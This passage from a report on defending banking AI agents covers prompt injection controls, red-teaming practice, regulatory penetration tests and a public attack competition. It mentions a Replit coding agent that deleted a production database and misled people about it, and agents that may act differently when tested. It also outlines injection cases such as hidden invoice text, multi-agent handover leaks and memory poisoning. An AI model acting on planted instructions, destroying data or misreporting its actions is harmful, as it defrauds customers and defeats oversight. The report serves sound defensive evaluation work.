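3. A second, quarantined model reads the file and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so text hidden in the bill can corrupt its answer but can't make it call anything.
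4. The software records where each value came from. The account number now carries a tag that names the file as its source.
5. Before the payment tool runs, the software checks the values and their tags against a security policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

The program exists before anyone opens the bill, and it has no step that changes passwords, so a hidden instruction in the bill to change the user's password has no effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the values the program handles, such as the account number. If a thief has altered that number in the bill, the program passes it to the payment tool like any other value, and only the policy can stop the payment. A policy that refused every account number taken from a file would also refuse every genuine bill, so the bank needs its own record of the right account,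 as in the invoice case.

The tracking also has to work in practice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL's open-source code on AgentDojo with a different kind of attack, and 23.1% of the attempts succeeded in the normal mode with policies switched on. They succeeded because the code dropped the "untrusted" tag from values that the quarantined model extracted from a tool's response, so those values passed the policy check. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced the rate to 0%. The design held up, but a bank relying on it would have been exposed by the flaw in the code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any guarantee about where data can flow.

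CaMeL's protection also has a gap when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent got the data from a second agent, which managed the database, and passed the summary to a third, which sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the first agent put the summary into its written request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

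Each agent had followed its own rules. The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over a standard set of attacks, so it may understate the risk from attacks aimed at the handover between agents, like the job-applicant attack. A bank has this kind of handover if its email agent passes work to a payment agent.

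Peters-Gill and colleagues used no security policies in any of these runs because they didn't want the results to depend on an arbitrary choice of rules. That was reasonable for their question, but it means the runs tested the separation of plan and data and not the payee check, which a bank would care about most. Multi-CaMeL made the agents complete fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

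### What data labels cost in the simulated bank

Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how protection affects agents' performance on banking tasks. It introduces FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to computer-security research of the 1970s.

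A CaMeL agent fixes its plan at the start, while a FIDES agent decides step by step. The FIDES agent sees trusted data directly, but sees only a variable name in place of anything untrusted. To learn what a variable contains, it can have a quarantined model extract the answer, or open the variable itself. Opening it makes the agent's whole working text untrusted, after which the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. The design also allows questions with very narrow answers, such as yes or no, on the theory that such a short answer can't carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left that feature out of the AgentDojo trials.

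The trials used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and a type of attack that names the tools the agent is meant to misuse. In the simulated bank, 48 of these attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, seven against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

When nobody attacked, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES with its policy checks on completed 52.5%, a loss of about seven of the 16 tasks. The ordinary agent with the same checks, but without the hidden variables, completed 37.5%.

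Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures occurred because the control worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The file is untrusted, so once the agent reads it, the control blocks the payment or change of address that the user wanted. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on untrusted contents in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. This kind of control is hard to apply in banking because bills, payment requests and clients' emails provide both information and a reason to act.

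Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o made mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, completed more of them. Better models should keep reducing these failures, but they can avoid the ones caused by the policy only by not using the untrusted data. One task unexpectedly succeeded this way. The model had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged by the amounts and never opened the untrusted description, so the system allowed the change.

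The zero was also achieved with labels that marked every place an attack would come from. AgentDojo doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues added the labels themselves. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clean baseline, but a bank would have to label its own data without knowing in advance where attacks would come from.

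### Rules written for each task

A less drastic approach leaves the agent as it is and puts a checkpoint in front of its tools, much like the gateway in a zero-trust design. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a short list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.

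The agent often learns halfway through a task that it needs another tool, so the language model also revises the rules as the work goes on. An attacker's text could mislead the model during a revision. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each revision allows anything the old rules blocked. If it does, somebody has to approve it. Otherwise, it takes effect at once.

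*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the right tool but change one of its inputs. For example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a message from another source tells it to pay the same amount to a different account. A rule that allows the payment tool permits both payments. ToolFence turns the user's request into permissions that also specify where each input must come from, so the account number must come from that bill. When the agent needs something the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to grant it. These permissions are more precise than a list of allowed tools, but they don't stop an attacker who changes the account number in the bill itself, because the number still comes from the permitted source.

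*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls, which should appeal to banks because they have many such policies. The table compares these systems on AgentDojo with the tool filter, a much simpler defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts and removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the tool filter's results from AgentDojo's published logs, and *NOMOS* compared the filter with its own system.

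| Control | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, GPT-4o, recalculated from logs | 45.7% | 6.5% | About none (67.1% to 69.7%) |
| Tool filter, in the NOMOS comparison | 46.5% | 11.8% | Down 20.8 points |
| NOMOS | 46.5% | None | Down 8.3 points |
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About none |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | Down 2.0 points |

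In the two tool-filter rows, the same defence did not reduce the number of tasks completed in one comparison but reduced it by a fifth of all tasks in the other, so the other rows are only a rough guide. The log-based comparison covers only 76 tasks, and its margin of error for the undefended agent runs from about 38% to 53%, so differences of a few points between defences can easily come from the choice of tasks.

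Even so, controlling an agent's tools works much better than reminding it of its task. When the user's request was repeated to the model after each tool call, which adds almost no overhead, 25% of attacks still succeeded in the first comparison and 32% in the second. Much of the benefit of tool controls comes from the crudest form of least privilege, a list of allowed tools written by a model. The last few percentage points of attack success matter more to a bank than to most users, because a payment agent needs its payment tool and the tool filter does not control who gets paid.

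Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. The solver guarantees that the rules never widen without approval, so it gave no protection in those runs, and the low rate came from the language model writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were requests for more permissions, which should limit approval fatigue.

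*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its limits, and that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand. The solver addresses the first objection only if somebody refuses to loosen the limits. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that change what the agent writes but not what it does, such as one that inserts a false statement into a reply to a client.

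On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. They stopped the remaining attacks with handwritten rules. A bank with a register of approved tools would already know which ones to trust.

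Attack success also depends on the agent's model. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks worked before any control, and Progent cut that to 0.5%. The proportional reduction is similar, but a recent model's attack success rate will probably start below 40%, so a bank that buys one shouldn't expect a 39-point drop.

Few of these experiments report how much the controls slow an agent down. ToolFence's developers timed a subset of runs and found that their system took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. The delay hardly matters for an agent that prepares supplier payments overnight, but CaMeL would probably be too slow for a customer chat agent, where a ten-second reply would take about two minutes.

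### Research under the name of zero trust

Progent and ToolFence implement much of zero trust, with a decision on each tool call and least privilege for each task, but neither was presented as zero trust. Papers that use the term generally report less measurement.

Some papers only propose a design. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) combines verifiable identities for agents, a directory of agents and monitoring of their behaviour. The paper focuses on instructions that lie dormant in an agent's memory until a later event triggers them, a real problem that a check on today's input would miss. It supports the design with a mathematical analysis that puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. That limit depends on assumptions about attackers and detectors, and a bank can't tell from the mathematics whether its own systems meet them.

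Despite its title, *SecureBank* (Biao, 2025) is the least informative of these papers on this subject. It describes a zero-trust architecture for banks that weighs the financial risk of a transaction along with identity, device and context, but its experiment tests only the risk score. Biao trained a simple statistical model on a public set of 284,807 card transactions and tested it on 56,962 of them. The model caught 76 of the 99 frauds and wrongly flagged 31 legitimate payments. The data contain no identities, devices or access requests, and the experiment involves no AI agent or attacker. The results show, unsurprisingly, that a fraud score could feed into a policy decision point, and Biao says they don't validate the wider architecture.

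*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) addresses the question much more directly. In its design, the agent can only propose a financial action, in a fixed format that states the amount, recipient and payment route. Independent software checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy and any approvals. If the proposal passes, the software issues a short-lived, single-use token that is valid only for that exact action. The payment system checks the token again before it moves any money, so nobody can change the recipient after the token is issued.

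One experiment compared three set-ups using 36 scripted attacks, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. An agent with direct access to the payment system let all 36 through. A second set-up, which checked the rules inside the agent's own software, let 20 through. It caught excessive amounts and missing approvals, but not outdated policies, injected instructions, reused tokens, or changes to the recipient or route after the check. The full design let none through. All three set-ups accepted the eight legitimate requests.

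The test used no language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks, the defence and both weaker set-ups. They point out that a mandatory check should produce a rate of exactly zero. The test is more like a demonstration that the parts fit together and that the last check belongs at the payment system itself. The 20 out of 36 is not a failure rate for banks that put their rules in the agent's software.

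The supercomputing study by Li and colleagues, which supplied the idea of the hijacked authorised agent, did measure security on real hardware. Once a second, their system compares an agent's actions with a profile of permitted behaviour. It detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, typically after half a second. The checks used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. The best of four more conventional defences, run on recordings of the same attacks, caught two of the four kinds. The system raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but that is too few to estimate how often a busy bank would see one.

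This control contains attacks only after detecting them, so some harm occurs first. Between 50 and 519 bytes had left the system by the time it detected an attack. That is negligible for a research dataset measured in terabytes, but 519 bytes could hold a password or more than a dozen international bank account numbers, which have at most 34 characters each. An instant payment may also be irreversible half a second after it starts. For a bank, this kind of monitoring makes sense alongside a gateway that blocks bad payments beforehand.

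### When models enforce the policy

In all the designs with good results, ordinary software makes the final decision. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tried giving that job to language models. Its policy decision point consists of nine agents, all running on one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, that check identity, certificates, threats and device health, among other things. Some agents can refuse a request outright, while the others give scores that a formula combines into a decision.

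Roy and colleagues tested models on 160 invented access requests in a simulated military network with drones and sensors. Half the requests were legitimate, and half had faults such as a failed login check or outdated software. The models decided 95% of the requests correctly. By the published counts, they wrongly approved three and wrongly refused five. In the timed examples, a decision took between 45 seconds and a little over two minutes.

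Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as plain if-then rules. The rules got all 160 requests right, in less than a thousandth of a second each.

They argue that models could still be worth having because they explain their decisions, adapt faster and may recognise threats that no rule covers. That may be true, but the experiment couldn't show it because the 160 requests contained only faults that a rule can describe. None of the requests tried to persuade the models to grant access either, which is the first thing an attacker would try. A faster and more capable model than Llama 3.1 would narrow the gap in speed and accuracy, but it might still be persuaded by the text it reads.

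Progent suggests a better division of labour, in which a language model drafts the rules and ordinary software enforces them. The model does the drafting because it is tedious and needs some understanding of the task. People can read the draft before it takes effect, and the software gives the same answer to the same request every time.

### From simulated accounts to a real bank

AgentDojo's banking environment simulates a customer's personal assistant with access to one account. It has no supplier records, purchase orders or second reviewer. Agents inside a bank mostly do narrower, more repetitive work, so the results are probably too pessimistic for some uses. FIDES refused to pay bills because it had only the bill to rely on, whereas a bank's gateway could check the account number against its own records and allow the payment. For open-ended work, such as finding out why a transfer failed,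 the results may be too optimistic, because real investigations involve more systems and more untrusted text than any of the 16 tasks.

The simulated bank has so few tasks that each one is worth six percentage points of utility. If no attack succeeds in 144 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, and these trials aren't independent because they reuse the same nine goals. A 2% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can send ten thousand emails to a bank. Success rates also don't measure the size of the loss, since stealing ten euros and emptying the account each count as one success.

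For a fixed rule, however, software faults and gaps in coverage are a bigger concern than sampling error. If the software works and the rule covers the case, a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts will block every attempt. CaMeL's lost tags were a software fault that outside testers had to report. Coverage depends on who writes the rule, and the experiments are weakest on this point. In most of them, the defence's developers knew which attacks would follow when they chose the policies, and often the labels and the weaker alternatives as well. Progent is a partial exception, because a language model wrote most of its rules from the user's request.

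Test methods also affect the results. The auditing study replayed recorded runs and removed the tool calls that its system flagged. The study warns that this overstates security, and a blocked agent in live use may well try another route. Many of the attacks are also fixed texts that nobody adapted to the defence being tested. Several of the main results come from GPT-4o, which is now two years old.

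The evidence is fairly firm that controls outside the model stop most or all of the standard attacks. Several teams found this using different models and mechanisms, and nobody found that the controls make matters worse. It is much less certain how much useful work is lost. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly half, and depends more on the task than on the product. A bank could measure its own loss with fairly little effort by taking a few hundred past cases from one department, having the staff who know the work write the rules, and then having a separate team write the attacks without telling the rule-writers what to expect.

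## How continuous adversarial evaluation works

A bank that has put its invoice agent behind a gateway still doesn't know how often a line of white text would get the agent to attempt a bad payment, or whether somebody has left a way round the gateway. Continuous adversarial evaluation is a way to find out. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The testers list what an attacker could want, such as a payment to a new account, a copy of the supplier list, or a stalled payment run on the last day of the month.
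2. For each goal they choose types of attack that might achieve it, usually with the help of a published catalogue.
3. People and programs write the attacks, for example two hundred doctored invoices.
4. The testers run them against a copy of the agent that has the real one's model, instructions, tools and permissions, but works on fake accounts.
5. A program inspects those accounts afterwards and scores each attempt.
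6. Developers repair the weaknesses.
7. Each attack that worked joins a permanent set, which the bank runs again on every later version.

The list of goals comes first because many successful attacks don't matter. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm built a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall and had DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, attack it. The assistant refused to give a recipe for boeuf bourguignon, then supplied one when the user asked for it inside a Python script for a hotel booking. The testers also got the assistant to put fake records in the hotel database. A bank that counted these two successes equally would learn very little about its exposure.

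### The OWASP list

The best-known catalogue of risks for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the security community OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists JPMorgan, ABN AMRO and the FCA among the organisations in the catalogue's public consultation. The right-hand column below shows how each risk applies to the invoice agent.

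| Risk | What goes wrong | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | A white line in an invoice asks for payment to another account |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | An invoice asks the agent to split a €9,000 bill into two payments below the limit |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses authority that nobody meant to give it | A message points the agent to Marta's own password in an old file |
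| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plug-in or agent is compromised | A currency converter returns a rate with instructions attached |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it shouldn't | An attachment asks the agent to run a script that will "repair" it |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone corrupts stored information that the agent uses later | One invoice gets the agent to note a change of bank, and another relies on the note a week later |
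| Insecure inter-agent communication | An outsider fakes or alters messages between agents | A false message from the purchasing agent confirms an order that doesn't exist |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through several agents and tools | A false fraud alert leads other agents to freeze every supplier |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something unsafe because of what the agent says | The agent tells Marta that it has verified a new account |
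| Rogue agents | An agent acts well outside its purpose | After a hundred failed payments, testers check whether the agent has begun deleting records of them |

The categories overlap, and real attacks often combine them. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a false entry in an assistant's memory corrupts its check of a supplier payment. The assistant assures a finance employee that the payment meets the bank's policy, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. This attack combines memory poisoning with misplaced trust, so a team that tested the memory and the approval screen separately might miss it.

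### Writing the attacks and copying the agent

Programs can write far more attacks than people can, but people are better at attacks that depend on knowing the business. DeepKeep used an automated agent to attack the travel assistant at scale, while researchers handled the trickier, multi-turn conversations by hand. In an automated search, a language model typically receives the attacker's goal and the target's last response, and writes a better attempt. A bank should also ask its clerks for ideas, because Marta, for example, knows which suppliers' invoices nobody double-checks.

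Some attacks take two sessions. In the Cornwall test, the owner of the lowest-rated hotel in Newquay added a fake official notice to the hotel's own database entry, stating that the other hotels had lost their licences. Later, a different user asked an ordinary question about where to stay, and the assistant recommended only that hotel. Testers have to plant the text in one session and look for the harm in another, because they can't find this kind of flaw by sending one message and reading one reply.

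The copy has to match the real agent closely. If the test account has no right to prepare payments, the attacks will fail for a reason that doesn't apply in the live system. Running the attacks twice, with the gateway on and then off, also helps. If the agent attempts 30 bad payments in 1,000 tries and the gateway blocks all 30, no money would have left, but the bank now knows it depends entirely on the gateway to stop them.

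### Scoring what the agent did

An agent's own account of events is a poor guide to whether an attack worked. In another of DeepKeep's attacks, a user combined a fake system instruction with a story of personal hardship, and the assistant confirmed that it had added a free night to the booking. DeepKeep had access only to the assistant's public interface, so it could not tell whether the free night had really been added. Scoring an agent by its replies can also miss real damage. Sotiropoulos recounts how a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database and then, according to the chief executive, gave misleading answers about it.

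A more reliable scorer compares the accounts, records and outgoing mail before and after each attempt, as AgentDojo does. This comparison can miss harm from what an agent tells customers, which can bind the bank. Milliman cites a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 made Air Canada honour a fare its chatbot had invented. Such answers have to be read and judged, and at scale another language model usually does this.

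Automated judges make mistakes, which matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the failures, it will raise about 100 false alarms. People then have to read about 110 transcripts to find the 10 real successes. Successes that the judge misses are worse, because nobody reads those transcripts.

### Repairs and permanent tests

The best repair is usually a rule outside the model, like the payee rule. Rewriting the agent's instructions or adding a guardrail (a filter on the model's inputs or outputs) only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Milliman tested DeepKeep's filter on the assistant's incoming messages, and it blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. DeepKeep sells the filter and also did the red teaming, and Milliman doesn't say how many attacks were tested. Even if the filter does block 94% of attacks,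 an attacker making independent attempts would probably get one past it within 12 tries.

A single re-test can't show that a repair worked, because a language model's output varies from run to run. *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the regulators warned in November that AI systems firms use to look for their own weaknesses can give different results across repeated assessments. The same applies to an agent under attack. If an attack worked one time in five before the repair, it has an 80% chance of failing the next test even if the repair did nothing. The chance of it failing fourteen tests in a row would be below 5%.

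The permanent set of attacks also becomes less useful as developers get used to it. They may block the exact sentence that worked and leave the weakness in place. Running new variants of each old attack and hiding some attacks from the people making repairs both help.

### When to test again

Sotiropoulos advises regular red teaming and warns against treating assurance as "one and done". For the invoice agent, five kinds of change should trigger a new run:

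- **Model.** The supplier releases a new version or retires the one the bank has pinned. This calls for the fullest test.
- **Instructions.** A sentence that tells the agent to stop bothering staff with questions might also stop it from questioning a strange invoice.
- **Tools.** A new tool can combine with the old ones in ways nobody has tried, like the power to edit suppliers' email addresses.
- **Data sources.** If the agent starts reading suppliers' websites, anyone who can edit those sites can send it instructions.
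- **Permissions.** Raising the payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000 may leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but each successful attack can now cost ten times as much.

The bank also needs to test on a schedule, because attackers keep learning even when the agent stays the same. It can run the permanent set of attacks automatically before every release and block the release if an old attack works again. Lloyds already uses automated adversarial testing, according to Infosecurity Europe (2026). A long search by human testers costs more, so it makes sense to save it for new models, new tools and large increases in permissions.

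### Penetration tests and threat-led tests

For years, banks have paid people to attack their systems. A conventional penetration test checks a defined set of systems for technical flaws. According to the security vendor Penetrify (2026), the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires nearly all financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, and penetration testing is among the methods. A penetration test might confirm that the invoice agent's server has every security update without testing how the agent responds to an invoice.

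A threat-led penetration test is a more ambitious, supervised test in which specialists imitate real attacks on a financial firm's live systems. The UK has run a scheme of such tests, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists three occasions for a test: the regulator requests one as part of normal supervision, the firm volunteers and the regulator agrees, or an incident prompts one. It sets no fixed interval between tests.

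The regulator identifies the important services to test, the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on the scope. An outside company researches who might attack the bank and how, and testers then carry out those attacks. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the exercise. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks of testing, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Afterwards, the regulator supervises the repairs.

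DORA requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led tests. The tests follow TIBER-EU, an existing European framework, according to Blaze Infosec's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA*. *DORA Article 26*, on the reference site DORA TLPT, says firms must be tested at least once every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attacks. The bank's defenders don't know that a test is under way. When it ends, they review it with the attackers, and the authority issues an attestation. DORA TLPT gives 17 January 2028 as the deadline for the first cycle. Banks classed as significant must use outside testers, according to *DORA* by the Austrian supervisor, FMA.

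| | Conventional penetration test | CBEST | Threat-led test under DORA | Continuous adversarial evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Often yearly | When the regulator requests or agrees to one | At least every three years | After each relevant change, and on a schedule |
| Scope | A defined set of systems | Live systems behind important services | Live systems behind critical functions | Usually a copy of one agent, with its tools and permissions |
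| Supervision | The bank | UK regulators | The responsible EU or national authority | The bank |
| AI agents | If the bank includes them | If they support a service in scope | If they support a function in scope | Always |

Threat-led tests can include AI agents, but there is little public evidence that any have. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. They exploited weak passwords, excessive permissions, poorly separated networks and employees who fell for phishing. The review discusses AI as part of the business environment and as a tool for attackers, but has no finding on banks' own agents. The testers may still have tested agents, because the review reports only the most significant weaknesses.

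CBEST could test an AI agent without much change. Its testers already imitate malicious insiders with high privileges, and a hijacked payment agent is much like such an insider. The testers could start by assuming that an attacker controls the agent and see how far they get. This would show whether the bank's security staff notice the attack, which tests on an isolated copy of the agent can't show.

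Regulators and testers mostly treat AI as a weapon for attackers or a tool for testing. The Bank of England's 2027 operational resilience stress test will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but it assesses how firms respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and disruption. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by CREST, the body that accredits CBEST testers, in which 81% of 26 threat-led testing companies used AI beyond experimentation. A bank could therefore undergo a test that relied heavily on AI but never attacked the bank's own AI agents.

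Long gaps between threat-led tests are a particular problem for agents, because a bank might change its agent's model six times over three years and a threat-led test would cover only one of those versions. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" that should add to a firm's internal testing, and APRA has criticised point-in-time assurance of AI.

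### How much a clean result proves

If the bank runs 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attack succeeds, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

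Even a 1% success rate is a concern, because a thief can keep sending invoices at almost no cost. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and 95% after 300. At 7%, about the rate for an undefended Claude Sonnet 4 on AgentDojo, a thief has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

These calculations give the chance of a theft but not its cost. Access controls come in here, and a simple formula connects the two safeguards:

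expected yearly loss ≤ attempts per year × success rate × loss limit per success

Before the bank added its payee rule, only the €5,000 limit restricted how much a thief could steal through the invoice agent in one payment. With 1,000 attempts a year and a success rate of 1%, the expected annual loss is at most 1,000 × 0.01 × €5,000, or €50,000. The bank estimates the success rate by testing and sets the loss limit through access controls. Without testing, it would have to allow for every attempt succeeding, which could lose it €5 million a year. A single successful attempt could empty the agent's account if there were no payment limit.

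A bank can also use the formula to decide where to focus its effort. Cutting the payment limit to €500 would reduce the expected loss to €5,000 and requires changing only one line of a policy. Showing that the success rate is ten times lower would take 3,000 attempts without a success, and probably a better model too. For payments, tightening the limit is usually easier. Testing matters more for harms that are hard to cap, such as leaking a client's records.

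Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. If the bank blocks a sender after three failed attacks, a thief with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% over 100 attempts, at least until the thief finds a new address. Without such a limit, the number of attempts is the least certain figure in the formula, because it depends on the attackers and the bank can only guess it.

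### Adaptive attackers and correlated failures

The formula is accurate only to the extent that the test attacks resemble the real ones. If one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never work, testers who try many wordings will measure a success rate of about 1%. A thief who finds the one that works will use it for all 1,000 attempts, and the loss could reach €5 million instead of €50,000. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can succeed almost every time even when the average success rate in testing is low.

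The thief can often practise without touching the bank's system, by renting the model the bank uses, giving it similar tools and trying out wordings. The bank would see none of the failed attempts. The success rate in the formula should therefore come from the most determined attackers the bank can hire, with full knowledge of its defences, and not from an average over a standard set of attacks.

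Correlation also makes a test look larger than it is. Three hundred attempts might consist of 30 ideas, each worded in ten different ways. If all ten wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the bank has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the success rate is close to 10%, not 1%. The expected loss could then be nearly €500,000. Most real tests probably fall between full correlation and none, so a bank should count the different ideas in a test as well as the attempts.

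Correlated failures can change the size and frequency of losses even when the estimated average is right. An expected loss of €50,000 a year could mean ten thefts of €5,000 every year, or a 1% chance each year that one attack wording works a thousand times, costing €5 million, with no loss in other years. The first is a routine business expense, but the second might lead to dismissals. Using the same model for twenty agents makes the second pattern more likely, since one wording may work on all of them.

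Limits on total losses are the best protection against this pattern. Even if a wording works every time, the bank loses less than €20,000 before someone stops the invoice agent, provided the agent's daily limit and the nightly comparison against the supplier records both work. The testers should therefore attack those controls too.

### Gaps, costs and live systems

A clean result shows only that the model resisted the attacks someone thought to test. The OWASP list covers general risks, so it can't include the habits of one accounts department. A tester would have to know that the bank confirms changes to supplier details by email to find the attack that changes a supplier's email address and then its account number. Milliman expects both the list and the attacks to keep evolving. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result can overstate how safely an agent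 will behave in use.

The cost of testing rises quickly with the number of agents. A bank that ran 3,000 attacks on each of 20 agents every week would make about 3.1 million runs a year. At an assumed ten cents a run, that is roughly €312,000, excluding the cost of reviewing transcripts. This would be reasonable for agents that can release large payments, but not for ones that schedule meetings. The most an agent's failures could cost in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the loss limit, and it makes little sense to spend more than that on testing the agent.

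Since no copy matches the live system perfectly, a bank will want to run some tests on the real one, where mistakes can hurt customers. DeepKeep asked the travel assistant for everything about every hotel in Cornwall, and the assistant repeatedly called an outside service until it hit the usage limit. On a bank's live system, the same test could cut off real customers. To manage such risks, CBEST lets the control group halt the exercise at any time.

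Testing companies are similarly cautious about letting AI act on its own in live systems. Pogorelec reports that none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let AI run tests autonomously. In the wider survey, 92% said that sending a client's information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval. But if a person has to approve each step, the simulated attack slows down and the bank learns less about how it would cope with a real one. For routine live checks, a bank can use harmless attacks, such as giving the agent an invoice containing an instruction to pay one euro into an account the bank owns, and set the test to stop as soon as any other money moves.

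## What attack studies show about current models and filters

Researchers and hobbyists have attacked frontier models in public for years, so a bank can learn something about its agents before running its own tests. Most of these attacks target the model or its guardrails, with no gateway behind them. A successful attack therefore means that an agent took a harmful action in a simulation, and a bank with a sound payee rule might have lost nothing to the same attack.

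### The Gray Swan competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack AI agents for $171,800 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest and helped judge it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 frontier models. The contest used 44 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Each agent had rules to follow, and an attempt succeeded if the agent broke the targeted rule.

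More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model broke its rules in every setting. Indirect attacks, the kind that worry banks most, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For actions the agent was forbidden to take, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but those choices are unlikely to account for such a wide gap. A supplier's evidence that a chatbot resists hostile customers is therefore weak evidence that the same model would resist an attack hidden in an invoice.

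More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. Extra reasoning time made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant but had almost no effect on OpenAI's o3-mini.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per setting, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of settings. With ten attacks per setting, most models broke their rules in nearly all settings. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the results apply to an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks rather than a beginner.

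Many attacks also transferred from one model to another. Those that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to swap in a new harmful task, worked in 58% of settings on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3. A bank with twenty agents from three suppliers may therefore still find them all vulnerable to the same attack.

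### Attacks that cover their tracks

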